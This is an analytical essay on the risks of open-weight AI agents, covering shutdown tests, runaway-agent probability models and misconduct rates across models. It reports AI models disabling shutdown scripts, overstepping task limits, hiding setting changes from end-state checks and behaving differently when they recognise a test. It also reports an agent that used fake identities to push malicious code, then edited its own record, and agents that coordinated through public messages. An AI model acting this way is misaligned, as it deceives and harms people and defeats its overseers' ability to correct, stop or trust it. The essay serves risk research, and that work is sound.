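Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes an academic prototype that runs open-weight models on the computers it has compromised, so that other people supply the computing power. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere. This has always been true of computer viruses, and people eventually clean up most outbreaks. An AI model can also adapt to each computer it reaches, but it needs far more computing power than an ordinary virus, which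 limits where it can run and makes it easier to notice.

### Tests of shutdown

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access. The model was the most used on the routing service OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October.

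Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the shutdown test. While solving a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer, the model received a warning that the next problem would trigger a script that ended its work. It could accept this or change the script and continue. With only the warning, the model disabled the script in 39% of trials. When the researchers also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the script in 2.56% of trials.

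Fangcun's researchers think the model's drive to finish the job can override caution, but they do not claim that it consciously wanted to avoid shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. In some trials it changed the computer's settings to get round a restriction and then restored them, so someone checking only at the end might have found nothing wrong. Fangcun adds that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it may act differently in normal use.

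ScienceAlert's *AI's Big Red Button Doesn't Work* reports on a Palisade study from September 2025 that gave 13 leading models much the same task. Without instructions about the shutdown, 8 of the 13 interfered with it at least once in 1,000 trials. When told to allow it, 6 still interfered. xAI's Grok 4 interfered in 92.6% of trials when it had no instructions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 always complied unless the researchers told them to avoid shutdown. Most of these models were hosted, so the behavior is not limited to open-weight models. But xAI can retrain Grok and replace it for all its users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

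Concordia AI ran a comparable test on V4 Pro 0813 and got a similar result. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised the test, and advises care in interpreting the numbers. DeepSeek was its client, but Concordia AI says DeepSeek had no say in the tests or findings and had agreed the fee in advance.

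The two DeepSeek experiments reduced the interference in different ways, and only one of these is sure to remain available once the weights are published. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can tell it to allow shutdown. An operator who knows about the problem can therefore remove most of it, at least under conditions like Fangcun's, but one who wants the agent to resist can omit the instruction or write the opposite. Guardrails around the model work only if the operator chooses to install and run them. The 40% figure is therefore the better guide to how an agent will behave when someone downloads and starts it without much thought.

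In both experiments the off switch was a file that the model could edit. Editing files would not let an agent stop someone from unplugging its machine, and the agent could not easily stop a cloud company from suspending it. A provider's control over a hosted model is also outside the agent's reach. For a downloaded model, the local script may be the only off switch that anyone has set up, and the tests suggest that the operator should add another that the agent cannot access.

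### What can still stop an agent

Nobody appears to have documented a population of AI agents that supports itself outside human control. The Palisade study and the academic prototype were experiments, and OpenAI's agents in July depended on OpenAI's own computing power.

An agent with public weights still depends on computers and payment services that other people control. Cloud companies can close its accounts, banks can freeze its payments, and someone who finds it running on their hijacked computer can switch the computer off. Cloud companies have the most power over agents that run the largest models, but they first have to notice the agent. One that pays its bills and does ordinary work may look like any other customer, while one that attacks other systems gives people a reason to trace it. Most persistent agents will also have an owner who can be identified by name and payment records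 and who has something to lose.

An agent also becomes less able to sustain itself as it ages. One that sustains itself by breaking into computers will find fewer vulnerable ones as defenders patch their systems, and one that sells a service will lose customers to cheaper and better competitors.

But an agent can change the weights it runs on. Palisade's agents installed a different model from the one they were running on, and an agent with enough money and computing power could likewise replace its own model whenever a developer published a stronger one, while keeping its memory and software. An agent that upgraded this way would fall behind only as far as the best open-weight model did. A late restriction on new releases would therefore be useful against agents in a way that it isn't against existing copies. It would stop agents from upgrading to better weights, though they could still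 try to use hosted models under somebody's account.

The claim that nobody can recall released weights applies fully to agents. The claim about repair also applies, and it matters more for agents because an unattended agent has nobody to install a correction. People can still stop a running agent if they can find and control its machine, but while the weights are public, they cannot rule out someone starting it again.

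According to 刘, DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. By that standard, a developer loses control of each copy once someone downloads it, and any control that remains belongs to the person running the copy. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that training a model to behave well is not enough, and that agents also need outside monitoring and protection while they work. A provider can do much of that for agents on its servers, but the operator has to do it for a downloaded model. Once an agent has escaped its operator's control, only the companies and people whose machines and accounts it uses can notice it.

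## How rare agent failures add up when a model never goes away

People can keep starting new agents from published weights for years, so a failure too rare for any one operator to worry about may still happen to somebody. How likely that is depends on how often agents fail and how long people keep using the model.

### The chance of at least one bad failure

Suppose people set up n agents that run on a model and leave them to work, and each agent has the same small probability p of escaping its operator's control. If one escape doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that no agent escapes is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pn), where pn is the average number of escapes to expect.

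Nobody knows p, the chance of failure per deployment, for any model, and the figure of one in a million used here is invented. If a provider hosts such a model and corrects the fault after 100,000 deployments, the expected number of failures, pn, is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. After a million deployments without a correction, pn is 1 and the chance is 63%.

People can keep using the old weights of an open-weight model, and the table shows how much depends on how that use declines. Each case starts at a million deployments a year.

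| Use of the uncorrected model | Deployments in five years | Chance of a bad failure in five years | Chance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 1.40 million | 75% | 76% |
| Halves every five years | 3.61 million | 97% | 99.9% |
| Half a million in year two, a third of a million in year three, a quarter in year four, and so on | 2.28 million | 90% | Tends to certainty |
| Stays constant | 5 million | 99.3% | Tends to certainty |

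When use halves every year, the total over all time is a million divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), or 1.44 million deployments. The chance of a bad failure levels off near 76%, although the weights never disappear. In the third case, use also falls towards zero, but so slowly that total deployments have no upper limit. Permanence therefore makes a bad failure certain only if people keep using the model or abandon it very slowly.

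Models also differ greatly in how many people use them. CAISI found that a month after its release, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss at the same age. If deployments were proportional to downloads, a model with a twentieth of the use in the first row would end with 72,000 deployments and a 7% chance of a bad failure.

### What the power to correct is worth

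The comparison with a hosted model overstates the advantage of hosting if the provider cannot tell what to correct. If p is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that the first 100,000 deployments produce no bad failure, so the provider would have to find the fault in its own tests or in milder incidents it sees on its servers.

A provider that learns of a problem only from the first bad failure can prevent only later ones. Suppose a model initially causes such failures at an average rate of one a year. If use halves yearly, an open-weight model causes 1.44 failures on average over its lifetime, while a hosted model that its provider corrects perfectly after the first failure causes 0.76. If use stays constant for ten years, the averages are ten and almost exactly one. The ability to correct a model therefore prevents far more failures when the model stays popular.

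The advantage also depends on p. If p is one in 100,000, a hosted model has a 63% chance of a bad failure in the 100,000 deployments before its provider corrects it. If p is one in 100 million, the open-weight model in the first row has only a 1.4% chance of one over its whole life. Permanence matters most when p is between these values, because a bad failure probably won't happen in the first 100,000 deployments but may happen in the next million or so.

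### How many runaway agents exist at once

The formula gives the number of escapes but not how long the escaped agents last. If r new runaway agents appear each year and last T years on average before somebody stops them or they run out of money, then about r × T of them exist at once. This is Little's law, from queueing theory. For example, if five new agents appear each year and each lasts six months, about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 exist at once.

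If the agents appear at random, at least one runaway agent would exist about 92% of the time (1 − e^(−2.5)). If people found and stopped each agent within a week, the average number at any moment would fall to about 0.1, and there would be none more than 90% of the time. Faster detection would therefore help a great deal, even though nobody could withdraw the weights.

If one deployment in a million produces a runaway agent, it takes five million deployments a year to produce an average of five new ones. If use halves each year, the number of runaway agents will soon halve each year too.

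If each runaway agent starts c others a year, the average number settles at rT / (1 − cT) instead. With five escapes a year, six months before each agent stops, and one copy per agent a year, the average is 5, twice the number without copying. At two copies a year, each agent replaces itself before it stops, and the number grows until something else limits it. A single escape could then be enough to start that growth, and the chance of at least one failure would be the figure that matters. If agents can't copy themselves outside a laboratory, as the evidence so far suggests, the average number is a better guide to the danger.

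### The 122 runs of July 2026

Testers usually measure failures per run, meaning one attempt at one task. A persistent agent may do thousands of runs, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run becomes about one in a million over a thousand runs. Reported failure rates are far higher than either.

AISI's *Incident Report* is the fullest account of real failures, and it breaks down the 122 runs of July 2026 by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

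In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

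AISI gave the agents internet access without the developers' filters and did not tell them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. This does not explain all of the overstepping, because it also happened in runs where agents had what they needed to solve the task properly.

All the agents that misbehaved ran on hosted models. Open models trail these in ability by only months, but that lag is a poor predictor of how often they will misbehave. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability across its cyber tests, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal.

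### Rates for open and hosted models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, including searching the internet for the solution. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder lists the cheating rates for the five models, each based on 475 runs.

Other studies have included open-weight models. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each of ten models 25 times in each of 35 simulated workplaces. While doing routine tasks, the agent came across a threat to its operation or goals, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity for misconduct. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) used constructed situations in which agents could bypass restrictions. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether models would resort to blackmail, running the scenario 100 times for each set-up.

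| Test | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating | None included | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, misconduct | DeepSeek-R1: 33.1% on average | Claude Sonnet 4.6: near zero; two Gemini models were the worst |
| *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, misconduct | DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen-3 family: above 85% | Gemini 3 Flash: above 85% |
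| Agarwal, blackmail | Kimi K3: 4%, or 22–26% in another set-up; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 98% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0%; GPT-4o: 13% |

The rates do not differ consistently between open and hosted models. In Agarwal's test, the two open-weight models had very different rates, and DeepSeek-R1's rate was more than twice as high in one study as in another.

Agarwal's two results for Kimi K3 are the most relevant to a released model. The lower rate came from Moonshot AI's own service, with the company's filter active and the model reasoning before it answered. The higher rate came from the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning switched off. Because he changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, the results don't show which one raised the rate. K3 never misbehaved in his two other scenarios, about leaking information and letting someone die. This was a small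 test by one auditor, but it suggests that a result from a developer's own service may not hold for the downloaded copy.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models on 30 hacking exercises in which agents had to find hidden text while staying within stated limits. The test deliberately placed the text outside those limits. The models exceeded the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, but these rates apply to tasks that agents could complete only by disobeying.

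### Why test rates are not field rates

At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, a hundred runs would almost certainly include at least one unsanctioned action. Far fewer problems have turned up outside tests. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because employees were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming. At AISI's rate, even ten million runs would have included about 820,000 with unsanctioned actions.

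A gap this large probably comes mostly from the different conditions, although the two counts also use different definitions and OpenAI's monitor may miss things. Chance is a poor explanation, because results within a single test can be stable. When *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) repeated 30 of its tasks three times, agents completed 75.7% of runs safely, compared with 74.6% for the same tasks in the main experiment.

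To see rare misconduct within a few hundred runs, researchers add temptation to the test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the threat and the opportunity, the misconduct rate fell to near zero for every model. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by any of four Claude models. One of them, Mythos Preview, had cheated in 7.8% of its cyber runs.

The software around a model matters too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with contradictory programming tasks in which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a human. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested open-weight models on simulated airline customer service. When the record showed that the agent had asked about an action and been told it was not allowed, gpt-oss and Gemma-4 each took the action in 0 of 99 cases, and a third model took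 it once.

Operators can make both changes without retraining the model, so a released model's failure rate can fall as careful operators add checks, even though its weights never change. The rate stays the same for operators who don't add them, and they may be the ones who leave agents unattended.

Tests can also understate the danger. AISI calls its cheating figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In the runs that Agarwal read by hand, Kimi K3 always stated that it was in a test. An agent that behaves better when it recognizes a test would fail more often in real use than its test results suggest.

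### How many clean runs would prove an agent safe

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that an agent with no failures in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of about 26%. In general, N runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million runs without a failure, under the same conditions as real use.

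In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare failures from a small set of requests. They did not assume that p is constant, since some requests are much likelier than others to produce bad behaviour. If the model fails on request 1 with probability p₁, on request 2 with p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They estimated these probabilities for the small set, including requests to which the model had responded safely, and worked out how fast the highest values rise as the set grows. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

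That is good for a forecast a hundred times beyond the data, but the method assumes the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones. A provider can check this by sampling its own traffic, while the developer of an open-weight model has no way to sample the requests sent to downloaded copies.

Researchers also want to produce rare failures on demand so they can study them before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, found that none of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple method of sampling the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those examples. For a failure that occurs once in a million samples, that would take about a million samples for each example.

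### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but agents that share weights also share faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products use the same few open models, an unresolved flaw can cause correlated failures across all of them. Agents can also affect one another directly. In AISI's July runs, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that month.

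If failures came in groups of ten but the average number stayed the same, a million deployments with a one-in-a-million failure rate would have a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, instead of 63%. The formula for independent failures can therefore overstate the chance of a first failure and understate how many failures would occur together.

The calculation also assumes that p is known. Suppose instead that a model is equally likely to have no such fault or to fail in two deployments out of a million. Its average p is still one in a million, but if use halves every year, the chance of a bad failure is 47%, compared with 76% when p is known to be one in a million. With constant use, the chance approaches 50%, and each year without a failure makes it more likely that the model has no fault. Defenders of a widely used open model could fairly cite such a record, provided that somebody would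 have noticed a failure.

A person can also direct an agent to do harm rather than wait for a one-in-a-million accident. UK AISI and CAISI directed Kimi K3 to attack a simulated network that had no active defenders, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 give 90%. Ten attempts produce one success on average, as many as a million ordinary deployments would produce by accident at the invented rate. Real networks have defenders, and an agent that breaks into one must also keep running, so the true rate of lasting escape is lower. But even a few people trying could easily account for more of the risk than all the accidents together.

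Most bad failures would probably do little damage, as AISI's 19 actions did. If one escape in a hundred caused serious harm, the 76% lifetime chance of an escape would mean a 1.4% lifetime chance of serious harm. Neither that fraction nor p is known, and the fraction is likely to rise as agents become more capable.

Improving defences limit the cumulative chance of a bad failure in the same way as falling use. If better monitoring and repaired software halved p, the chance of a bad failure, each year, the cumulative chance for a model in constant use would also level off near 76%. Better tools could instead raise p, since people can attach old weights to new software. If p doubled as fast as use halved, the cumulative chance would again approach certainty.

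People who abandon one open model often move to another, so a decline in one model's use doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk from open-weight agents. If a million deployments a year move from each release to the next and every release has the same fault rate, the total risk follows the last row of the first table, even though the risk from each model follows the first row. A developer can lower p in the next release, but this only helps users who switch.
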